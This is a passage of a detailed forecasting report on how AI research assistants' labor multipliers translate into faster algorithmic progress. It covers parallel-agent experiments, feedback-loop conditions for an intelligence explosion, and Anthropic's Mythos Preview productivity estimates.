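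Trammell believes that in the past, a shortage of researchers usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to use them. If so, historical data can't show how many researchers a field can use, because research rarely came close to that limit. A λ estimated from those data could be right for a labor multiplier of 4 and far too high for a multiplier of 10,000.

The argument is convincing at the extremes, since some limit must exist at any given time. It is much weaker for the near future, because nobody has shown that the AI workforces companies could soon run would be large enough to reach that limit. Trammell himself says that parallelization constraints might not delay an intelligence explosion at all, and that researchers have barely studied the strength of these constraints.

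### Do AI workers lose more or less than people?

AI workers can coordinate more easily than human ones. A new copy can start with everything an existing one knows about a project, whereas a new employee needs months to learn it. Copies can read each other's code and experiment logs directly, and they won't leave to start a competing company. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time increase in the number who can usefully work together.

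AI companies may also be able to run fewer copies at a higher speed, and they gain more from doing so when λ is lower. Davidson's estimates for AI researchers already include this advantage.

The main disadvantage is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and overlook the same ideas. Trammell thinks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He considers this a severe limitation today, but thinks companies could eventually overcome it by training copies differently, perhaps even making AI teams more varied than human ones.

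Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates for *AI 2027* suggest how large this loss could be. Their factor of 3 for having 30 times as many researchers corresponds to a λ of nearly 0.6. If we count their whole penalty for copies, a factor of roughly one half, against the gain from added researchers, λ falls to about 0.2. Both factors are guesses, but they suggest that correlated mistakes could cancel most of the benefit of a larger AI workforce.

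The balance probably depends on the work. In engineering with a clear specification and automatic tests, easy coordination should matter more than shared mistakes, many of which the tests catch. When the hard part is thinking of an idea nobody has tried, a thousand copies may offer little more than ten. I therefore expect a higher λ for AI coders than for human coders, but not yet for AI researchers who choose their own directions.

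### Experiments with groups of agents

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and measuring how their progress grows with their number. His example is NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as efficiently as possible. The results would show the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise it. He also suggests studying the history of improvements to NanoGPT. People could have found these improvements at the same time if each works without the others, but probably had to find them in sequence if each makes sense only after the last.

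Such an experiment can separate λ from β, which historical data can't. If a group of N agents needs time T to raise efficiency from S₀ to S₁, integrating the Jones equation gives

N^λ · T = (S₁^β − S₀^β)/β

The right-hand side is the same for every group with the same starting point and goal, however hard ideas are to find. Comparing one agent with N agents therefore gives

λ = ln(T₁/T_N) / ln N

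where T₁ and T_N are the times they take. The time needed to reach a given result is a better measure than the final result, because a larger group also gets to the harder ideas sooner.

METR (2026) studied returns to research on NanoGPT, but it varied spending rather than the number of agents. It found that each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. A larger budget can pay for a longer search as well as a larger team, so this result does not separate λ from β.

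Other experiments from 2026 do vary the size of the group. In *Agensh* (2026), Zhan, Song and colleagues at Microsoft Research had between 1 and 1,024 agents rebuild existing programs from scratch within six hours, without a central manager. On pandoc, a document converter, 128 agents passed 30 percent of the tests by the half-hour check, while 32 agents took until the one-hour check and 8 agents until the 90-minute check. Zarov and colleagues trained a model to direct up to eight specialists. Across 12 benchmarks, these teams matched a single agent's average score in about a third of the calculated time, while producing the same amount of text.

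Putting these times into the formula gives rough values of λ:

| Experiment | Agents | Speedup | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zarov and colleagues, 12 benchmarks | 1 to 9 | about 3x | 0.5 |
| Zhan and colleagues, pandoc | 8 to 32 | 1.5x | 0.3 |
| Zhan and colleagues, pandoc | 32 to 128 | 2x | 0.5 |
| Zhan and colleagues, pandoc | 8 to 128 | 3x | 0.4 |

These are close to the values forecasters use, though I wouldn't give the agreement much weight. The pandoc times come from widely spaced checks on a single program, and the first row assumes the teams used all nine agents. The tasks also differ from research. Rebuilding a known program involves coordination and waiting, but the agents know what the result should do and can split it into parts, so they lose less to duplicated ideas.

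The largest groups show diminishing returns but no hard limit. On pandoc, going from 1 to 128 agents raised the final score from 34 to 51 percent, or about 2.4 points per doubling. Going from 128 to 1,024 raised it to 55 percent, or 1.4 points per doubling. Zarov and colleagues report a similar pattern from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which scores on 24-hour tasks kept rising from one to a hundred agents, but by smaller and smaller amounts. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents building web systems, found that output per agent rose at first as groups grew, before coordination overhead reduced it. That would put λ above 1 for small groups and below 1 for large ones.

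*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) includes a task much closer to AI research, in which agents try to improve the training of a small language model. Four agents working in parallel did no better than one. On a programming-contest problem, four agents improved the average best score by 21 percent, but the second half of their budget added only 1.2 percent. Letting them communicate didn't prevent such plateaus. On another problem, a team that periodically discarded its earlier sessions finished 15 percent ahead of agents that worked separately and kept theirs. This suggests that agents get stuck on their earlier approaches, and adding more agents of the same kind won't necessarily fix that.

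How the agents are organized matters a great deal. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same team structure without the training Zarov's team had used, each model's scores fell on 12 of 16 benchmarks. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents wrote low-level code for AI chips. Agents that shared their findings and had specialized roles produced code that took 2 to 28 percent less time to run than the code of agents working independently, and up to 34 percent less than the code of agents that shared findings without specialized roles. So in at least one case, sharing alone did worse than not sharing, presumably because all the agents followed the same leads. These results support Trammell's view that the return to extra researchers depends on technology that companies can improve.

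*ENPIRE* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from robotics, where each agent tested its own hypothesis on its own robot and adding agents drastically cut the time needed to find a method that worked. But every new agent came with a new robot, so the capacity for experiments grew as fast as the labor. An AI company that adds agents without adding chips would not get that extra capacity. A NanoGPT trial would therefore have to be run with a fixed total of experiment compute, to measure the product of λ and the labor exponent, and again with a fixed amount per agent, to measure the discount on all research effort.

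## Whether a higher rate of progress lasts

The progress multipliers in the earlier sections apply at the moment when AI makes research faster. A company that then finds improvements twice as fast also uses up the easy ones twice as fast, so the higher rate fades unless something speeds up research again.

### A one-time jump fades

In the Jones equation, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is

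g = R^λ / S^β

If research effort R suddenly becomes m times as large, efficiency S is still what it was a moment before, so the growth rate becomes m^λ times as high. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the change from then on:

d(ln g)/dt = λ·n − β·g

Here n is the growth rate of research effort. If effort triples every year, n = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. Before the jump, growth was steady, so the two terms on the right were equal and g was λn/β. The jump pushes g above this value, which makes the right side negative, so g falls until it is back at λn/β. This value is the same as before because the jump changed the amount of effort but not n.

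The company does keep a head start. Multiplying effort by m gives it the effort that hiring and new chips would have given it later anyway, once effort had grown m-fold at the usual pace. Its algorithms end up ahead of the old path by the time this growth would have taken:

head start = ln(m) / n

Suppose AI makes everyone at a company four times as fast. With Greenblatt's labor exponent of 0.55, research effort rises by a factor of 4^0.55 ≈ 2.14. If effort was already tripling every year, the head start is ln 2.14 / ln 3 ≈ 0.7 years, or about eight months. With λ = 1, the speedup fades as follows:

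| Time since the jump | Progress multiplier | Head start so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14x | 0 months |
| 6 months | 1.4x | 4 months |
| 1 year | 1.2x | 6 months |
| 2 years | 1.06x | 7.7 months |
| Eventually | 1x | 8.3 months |

This agrees with *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, which puts the half-life of such adjustments "on the order of months" because research inputs are growing so quickly.

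A smaller λ makes the jump smaller but also makes it fade more slowly, so the head start stays the same. At λ = 0.5, the same rise in effort makes progress only 1.46 times as fast at first, but the head start is still eight months. Idea difficulty β changes how much efficiency that head start adds, but not how long it is.

The formula applies λ to AI's contribution, but a serial speedup isn't subject to that discount, so progress jumps by the full 2.14x even if λ is 0.5. At that λ, matching the jump with parallel effort would take 2.14² ≈ 4.6 times as much effort, or 1.4 years of growth if effort triples each year. For a true serial multiplier of 4, the head start is therefore 0.7 years at λ = 1 and 1.4 years at λ = 0.5.

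A company whose effort grows slowly gains more time from the same jump. If effort grows by half each year instead of tripling, the head start from a 2.14-fold rise is 1.9 years. If effort doesn't grow at all, the lead keeps widening, because at λ = 1 the company reaches every later level of efficiency in less than half the time.

The steady rate itself falls if effort starts to grow more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* applies its equation to OpenAI's projections of compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The four-year delay is much longer than the head start from a fourfold labor multiplier, but the model leaves out labor, which could make up for some of the missing compute.

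The rate of progress stays higher only if research effort keeps growing faster than it did before. If AI doubled a company's research effort every year, on top of the yearly tripling from staff and chips, effort would grow sixfold a year and the rate of progress would settle at ln 6 / ln 3 ≈ 1.6 times its old value. A labor multiplier that rises to 4 and stays there doesn't produce a lasting increase in the rate.

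### When better AI raises research effort again

The labor multiplier could keep rising because better algorithms produce better AI, which can do more research. Suppose that a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by φ percent while staff and chips stay the same. Research effort is then proportional to S^φ, and the growth rate is proportional to

S^(λφ − β)

Each gain in efficiency makes further gains harder to find but also adds to the effort available to find them. Progress accelerates without any new staff or chips if λφ is greater than β. Since r = λ/β, the condition is

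r · φ > 1

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines the case in which AI does all the research. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so φ is 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1.

The report illustrates this with an AI that writes one paper a month. After two months, it has written the two papers needed to double efficiency, so there are then two AIs. If the next doubling needs 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Extrapolated without limit, this sequence would reach infinite efficiency after eight months. In reality, progress would slow as algorithms approached their physical limits.

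Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes a month. At r = 3, the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. At r = 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the five doublings still make AI software about 30 times better in under a year. A loop too weak to sustain itself could therefore still produce large improvements within a year if it started from a high enough speed.

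Before full automation, φ is lower. If better algorithms increase only labor, and experiments limit what labor can do, φ would be close to the labor exponent. With an exponent of 0.55, r would have to exceed 1.8.

Even below the threshold, the loop has a lasting effect as long as staff and chips keep growing. Adding the feedback to the steady-growth condition multiplies the long-run rate of progress by

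1 / (1 − r·φ)

At r·φ = 0.5, the rate of progress settles at twice what it would be without feedback. A company's progress could therefore be permanently faster without self-sustaining acceleration.

### Estimates of the return to research

To estimate r, researchers compare the growth of efficiency in a field with the growth of the effort behind it. Forethought collects these central estimates, all but the last from Epoch AI:

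| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Forethought gives the most weight to the computer vision estimate, which has a 90 percent interval of 0.8 to 2.4. The last row is much weaker evidence. Its estimate comes from dividing a median efficiency gain of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in US programming jobs and computer science degrees. Ho and Whitfill later estimated 1.9 for language models, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2.

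Eth and Davidson then adjust these numbers for two kinds of progress not included in them. Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools, multiply the gains from more efficient training and might double r. New capabilities, which efficiency measures don't fully capture, might double it again. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. They halve that range, to 0.5 to 2, if the amount of hardware is fixed, because past researchers had more computing power every year to find and test new algorithms.

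The final range is centered on 1 in log terms, so it doesn't settle whether full automation would lead to acceleration. Each adjustment is a judgment of about a factor of two, as large as the distance from the middle of the range to either end. Some evidence also suggests that gains overlap instead of multiplying. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the separate gains from several improvements to language model training multiply to 21.7x, but the improvements together gave only 7.9x. That experiment didn't cover fine-tuning or tools, so it bears only indirectly on Forethought's first adjustment.

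Long training runs could also slow the loop. Forethought expects them to delay an acceleration rather than prevent one, because a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its runs. For example, a 30-fold gain could allow a run that takes a third of the time and has the effect of ten times as much compute. For progress to keep accelerating, each run must be somewhat shorter than the last, which leaves less of each gain for making the AI more capable.

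### What another 1 percent costs

METR's study of NanoGPT gives more detailed evidence on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Two contributors estimated that they had spent 142 hours on six records, which together made training 9.8 percent faster. That is about 14 hours for each 1 percent. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code. Corrected for the model's tendency to underestimate, these estimates came to about 16 hours for each 1 percent, or roughly $2,500 by METR's calculation at $150 an hour.

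Each 1 percent improvement took about the same effort while training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. If doubling efficiency doesn't increase the effort needed for the next 1 percent, then 2^β ≈ 1 and β is close to 0. If β were 0, a one-time rise in effort would speed up progress permanently, and any feedback from better AI would make it accelerate.

METR doubts that this stability would hold over a wider range. Earlier in the contest, each 1 percent had cost only about $200, mostly because contributors were bringing in techniques others had already developed. Original ideas took about eight times as much work per 1 percent as copied ones. The estimates leave out the work behind the papers contributors drew on, and one contributor's roughly 500 hours of thinking and talking about the contest. Neither of the two contributors thought experience had made finding improvements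 quicker. Their tools and intuition had improved, but fewer ideas were left.

The same data can support an r above or below 1. By METR's estimates, contributors had put in labor worth about $50,000 by the end of the easy period and $250,000 by April 2026. Training time fell by 57 percent in between, so 2.3 doublings of cumulative effort produced 1.2 doublings of speed, which gives an r of about 0.5. But if the price of a 1 percent improvement stayed at $2,500, the next $250,000 would buy a hundred of them, or 1.4 doublings of speed for one doubling of effort. The value of r therefore depends on whether that price stays constant, and two years of data on one small model can't show that it will.

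METR also let AI agents try to improve on one of the later records, spending up to $10,000 per run on the agents and their experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. The agents found some improvements cheaply at first, but each additional dollar then produced much less. METR estimates that for budgets above about $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, the money would have been better spent on people. The agents used their chips inefficiently, and later models may do better. But if AI agents run out of ideas sooner than people do, measuring φ from the agents' first few successes would overstate the loop's strength.

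### The threshold of 15 percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into three parts that AI companies could measure. Progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The first part is r, and the product of the other two is φ. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score.

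They estimate that r is 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled every year. To estimate how much efficiency raises capability, they look at how models' scores rise with training compute and assume that more efficient algorithms have the same effect as more compute. By this estimate, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points, so one point requires about 15 percent more efficiency. At r = 1, that takes about 15 percent more cumulative research. The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional point of capability raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

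For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

They estimate that each additional point actually raises productivity by about 9 percent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's later survey about Claude Mythos Preview reported a fourfold gain. Spreading a factor of 4 evenly over 16 points gives 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09 per point. This calculation combines the productivity gain reported for Mythos Preview with the score of Opus 4.8.

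The 9 percent is probably too high as an average, since Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold labor multiplier very likely an overestimate. It is also a gain in labor, while the condition requires a gain in research effort. With a labor exponent of 0.55, that multiplier raises research effort by only about 5 percent per point.

An average over 16 points may still understate the current effect, because recent models have helped researchers much more than earlier ones did. If labor productivity doubled over the last 4 points, which would be half of the fourfold gain in log terms, each of those points raised it by about 19 percent. That would be above the threshold if research effort rose by the same percentage, but below it with a labor exponent of 0.55.

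The threshold is just as uncertain. If research effort is still tripling, algorithmic progress of 6x a year would lower the threshold to about 9 percent, and 10x a year would lower it to about 7 percent. But effort may now be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute for coding assistants suggests that it is.

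With their own numbers, r·φ is about 0.56. By the formula for a loop below the threshold, feedback would eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast as without it. At 5 percent per point, progress would eventually be about 1.4 times as fast. Both figures assume a constant effect per point, but they suggest that falling short of 15 percent still allows a considerable lasting speedup.

The condition also depends on which capabilities improve. An AI could become much better at optimizing algorithms while improving less at other work, in which case algorithmic progress would accelerate with little effect on most of the economy. Better AI can also raise revenue that pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add this second feedback loop to a larger model, in which progress can accelerate even if better algorithms alone can't sustain the acceleration. They don't yet have the data to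 estimate the combined condition.

### Separate conditions for efficiency and capability

A single measure of research effort implies that enough weak researchers can do anything a strong one can. Tadepalli notes that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per unit of compute.

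Progress accelerates only if AI becomes more efficient at the tasks it can already do and also learns new ones, both fast enough. If it only becomes more efficient at its current tasks, the remaining human tasks eventually hold back research. If it only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

Each condition compares a growth rate with the growth of research input, and the result has to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides growth of 0.92 a year in log terms, or about 2.5x, by growth of 0.86 in the staff of AI companies:

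0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

The capability calculation starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to better algorithms and counts only that share, because the condition has to hold without additional compute. Data on how long people took to complete a set of software and research tasks suggests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, the result is 3.45.

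Both conditions therefore hold at the central values, but the 95 percent intervals run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. In 200,000 simulations with varied inputs, the efficiency condition held in 56 percent, the capability condition in 85 percent, and both in 49 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an acceleration, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

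Small changes to the inputs can reverse the efficiency result. Including experiment compute in research input raises its growth rate from 0.86 to 1.15 a year, which lowers the ratio to 0.8. The efficiency growth rate is an average of four estimates, including one of only 1.1x a year for improvements that work equally well in small and large training runs. Without that estimate, the ratio would be about 1.26. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than learning all the other inputs together.

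The capability result is less certain than it looks because it depends on how quickly long tasks become rarer, which Tadepalli estimates from only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. Including tasks that take more than one hour lowers the ratio from 3.45 to about 1.4. The time horizon also comes from tasks with clear goals and automatic scoring, and AI may be slower to learn messier research work.

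### Why the two results differ

The papers have similar values for the return to research, 1 and 1.07, but differ more on φ, the extra research effort that comes from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate φ at about 0.56, based on how much AI has helped so far. In Tadepalli's model, AI eventually does almost all the research. Research effort then grows in proportion to efficiency when efficiency is the tighter limit, as it is in 80 percent of the simulations. This corresponds to a φ of 1.

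One estimate therefore describes the loop over the past two years, and the other describes it after much more automation. Both results could be right, because a loop that is too weak to sustain itself today could become strong enough later. The Tadepalli model never reaches full automation, but it assumes that the trend toward full automation continues at a constant proportional rate. If AI stopped learning new research tasks halfway, φ would stay lower.

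They also measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues include experiment compute in research effort and use the efficiency of training. Tadepalli includes only labor and mainly uses the efficiency of running models, because that determines how many AI researchers fit on the same chips. Since Tadepalli's model doesn't include experiments, its 49 percent leaves out one of the main reasons an acceleration might fail. It also leaves out AI with better research taste than any human, which could make an acceleration more likely.

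### Gains that appear only in larger training runs

One objection to all estimates of r from past data is that algorithms may have improved so quickly only because training runs kept growing. An acceleration on a fixed stock of chips would have to happen without that growth.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to reconstruct an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of training language models between 2012 and 2023. Most of the changes it tested helped small and large models about equally, and together they gave less than 10x. The switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 percent, in log terms, of the gain the paper can reconstruct. Both save more compute in larger runs, so a developer who stayed at a small scale would have seen much less algorithmic progress.

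Cunningham and colleagues cite annual rates from this research of 1.5x at small scale and 2.5x at frontier scale. If research effort tripled every year, r is 0.37 at small scale and 0.83 at frontier scale. With an r of 0.37, even full automation would fall well short of a self-sustaining acceleration.

The experiments behind these figures used models with at most 29 million parameters and covered only the main training run, so they provide little evidence about later stages such as reinforcement learning. Researchers might also find more algorithms that work well at a fixed scale if compute stopped growing.

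The NanoGPT contest suggests that such algorithms exist. Contributors had to reach the same performance on the same eight chips, and they made training about 33 times as fast between May 2024 and April 2026, a rate well above the 1.5x a year that the small-scale experiments suggest. But many of the early gains came from known techniques, some of which researchers may have found only because they had access to larger training runs, and part of the speedup came from using the chips better rather than from needing fewer operations. The later half of the contest is better evidence because the work was more original, and training time still fell by more than half in a little over a year with no increase in the size of the training run.

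## What AI companies' reported productivity gains imply for progress

Anthropic's 2026 figures are a useful test of these conversions because the company published both a labor multiplier and its view of how that multiplier affects progress. Both are in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document released with the model in April. Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with the model than with no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x.

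Anthropic combined this figure with its estimate of how strongly progress depends on researchers' output and got an overall progress multiplier below 2x. It estimated that doubling overall progress in this way would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the survey showed. Kwa quotes the card's stronger wording that the effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling.

Anthropic cares about a doubling because its safety policy treats one as a warning sign. An AI crosses the policy's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or if it doubles the pace of AI progress by automating research. A doubling caused by new chips or new staff wouldn't count. The main reason Anthropic gave for placing its model below the threshold was that the model didn't seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones, but the conversion from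 labor multiplier to rate of progress was also part of its case.

### The exponent implied by a 40x threshold

Anthropic didn't publish its labor exponent, but the threshold implies one. Ten times the surveyed uplift is a multiplier of 40. If that only doubles progress, then

40^a = 2, so a = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19

This treats all progress as algorithmic. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall rate, and the exponent is ln 2.5 / ln 40 ≈ 0.25. With either exponent, the 4x from the survey makes overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. By the company's own numbers, the effect might therefore be fairly small, and "below 2x" describes it only loosely.

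In his reply for Redwood Research, Greenblatt put the threshold for doubling overall progress at about 5.3x by his own formula, and at around 8x by his understanding of the AI Futures Project's model. Fitting a power law to each threshold, with algorithms at two thirds of progress, gives:

| Source of the threshold | Multiplier that doubles progress | Implied labor exponent | Overall progress at 4x |
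|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 5.3x | 0.55 | 1.75x |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8x | 0.44 | 1.6x |
| Anthropic | 40x | 0.25 | 1.3x |

Anthropic's exponent looks less extreme if its "uplift" is a parallel multiplier. With a parallel exponent λ of 0.5, having forty times the staff is equivalent to everyone working 6.3 times as fast, which gives overall progress of about 2.2x under Greenblatt's formula. An exponent of 0.25 is also near the middle of the range that Kwa used for parallel labor in METR's model. Anthropic doesn't specify in the card which kind of multiplier it meant. It treats headcount and productivity per person alike, saying only that doubling the rate of progress would take far more than a doubling of either.

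A shortage of experiment compute could also explain the threshold. If labor and compute matter equally today and ρ is −0.67, which makes them fairly strong complements, a serial multiplier of 40 makes algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, as Anthropic's claim requires. A multiplier of 4 already makes them improve 1.7 times as fast, which makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. In that case, Anthropic and Greenblatt would disagree much more about very large multipliers than about the present.

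Alternatively, the two may be describing different periods. Anthropic mentions that returns to research effort diminish over time, whereas Greenblatt ignores diminishing returns and estimates the immediate effect. With diminishing returns, a one-time rise in productivity has to be larger to double progress over a year or two than to double it immediately.

### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt was very skeptical of the 40x threshold if it refers to serial labor. His formula converts a 40x labor multiplier into 7.6x algorithmic progress and 5.4x overall progress. Even with an exponent of 0.3, the lowest he considers plausible, overall progress would be 2.35x. He asked Anthropic to publish the model behind its estimate, at least informally, or have a third party review it privately, because the company was using it to make decisions.

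He also doubted the 4x figure. In April he guessed, with low confidence, that the serial multiplier was about 1.55, and he thought Anthropic employees who had considered the question carefully would give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. A multiplier of 1.55 makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

This disagreement matters for forecasts. If Greenblatt became convinced that the multiplier was 4, his median date for an AI that fully automates coding would move from four years to about 1.3 years away. He says this is almost entirely because such a high multiplier would mean that AI is already further along than he thought, and only slightly because it would speed up future progress.

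The survey may have measured something other than serial labor. Anthropic did not publish the wording of its question or the number of people who answered it. If staff were thinking of the speedup on their current tasks, 4x is too high as a measure of serial labor. Greenblatt also says respondents may have been reporting a general impression. If so, "40x" might only mean that progress will have doubled by the time staff give answers around 40, and a labor exponent calculated from it would have no clear meaning.

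Such surveys have other weaknesses. The system card for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported an average of about 2.5x from 16 people, whose answers ranged from 1.3x to 8x. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

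METR's survey of technical workers produced lower figures (METR, 2026). Respondents, who were asked about each date in the same wording, estimated that AI changed the value of their work by 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5x for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Most respondents worked outside Anthropic and didn't have Mythos Preview, so 2x and 4x could both be right.

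### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa tried to avoid self-reports altogether by starting from the amount of code. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa worked out what this implies for a researcher's total output, adding that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him. He assumed that

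output = code^β · other work^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code grows by a factor of M and other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of M^β. With β at one half, eight times the code gives √8 ≈ 2.83 times the output.

This is a serial multiplier, so Kwa could put it into Greenblatt's formula, which gives 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77. He calls the result the speedup in AI research and development, which is the algorithmic progress multiplier in this report. If training runs keep growing at their old pace, overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. Kwa leaves out this adjustment, so he says a researcher multiplier of about 3.5 is enough for a doubling, while Greenblatt says 5.3.

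The power law assumes that researchers spend the same share of their time on coding as before. Kwa also tried CES functions in which they can shift their time, with σ now describing how easily code replaces a researcher's other work:

| σ between code and other work | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
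| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The multiplier barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because the 8x growth in code output is fixed. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved away from coding, so output per hour of coding must have grown by far more than 8x. If it is a good substitute, they will have spent more time coding, and a smaller speedup per hour is enough. The two effects cancel almost exactly when code output has grown by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8.

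Kwa considers the first row implausible because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5 percent of their time on code. Fixed proportions are impossible in his model. If half of the original work wasn't coding, and each piece of code still needed the same amount of that other work, speeding up coding could at most have doubled the amount of code.

The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa set to one half because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. If researchers used to spend 30 percent of their time coding, the multiplier is 1.9x, and at 70 percent it is 4.3x. Greenblatt's formula converts these multipliers into 1.4x and 2.2x algorithmic progress.

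A bigger worry is that AI may use more lines of code for the same job, so each line may be worth less than it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers, completed tasks contained about 1.8 times as many lines when developers could use AI (95 percent interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing by 1.8 reduces Anthropic's 8x to about 4.4x. Kwa thinks verbosity is unlikely to explain much more than that. Code per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise.

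People also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. To allow for this, he split code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumed that AI speeds up the high-stakes part much less. This lowers the multiplier to between 2.3x and 2.7x, and also correcting for verbosity lowers it to between 1.8x and 2.1x. However, the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code, which could make the estimate too low. If AI makes the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the original 2.83x becomes 3.2x.

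Kwa settles on about 2.5x. Other people can check the inputs to his method, but it assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. If they now write more code because it has become fun, the increase isn't evidence that the extra code is valuable.

The share of work done by AI points to a lower number. In its September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. In the simplest task model, 1/(1−f), that is a labor multiplier of only 1.35. It is probably too low, since AI also helps with the work that people lead, although people still have to supervise the work that Claude leads. The estimates compare as follows:

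| Basis for the multiplier | Labor multiplier | Overall progress at a = 0.55 | Overall progress at a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff survey | 4x | 1.75x | 1.3x |
| Code output, no corrections | 2.8x | 1.5x | 1.2x |
| Code output, corrected for value and verbosity | about 2x | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| Greenblatt's guess in April | 1.55x | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| Share of work led by AI | 1.35x | 1.1x | 1.05x |

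### The jump at Mythos Preview

Observed progress is one check on these predictions. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fitted one straight line to its best models' scores before a chosen date and another to those after it. Scores rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast after the date as before it, depending on which of three dates Anthropic chose.

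Anthropic concluded that AI was not the cause of this ratio. If it had been, the ratio would exceed most of the predictions above. Based on interviews with the people involved, the company attributed the gains to specific discoveries they had made without significant help from the AI available at the time. It shared details with external reviewers but not with the public. Staff had also credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions in its first weeks, but on investigation these turned out to be smaller than they first seemed. In some, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan.

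Anthropic added that any AI help behind the jump could have come only from earlier models, so the jump revealed nothing about what Mythos Preview itself would do for research. Greenblatt thinks this argument is backwards, because if weaker models had caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause a larger one.

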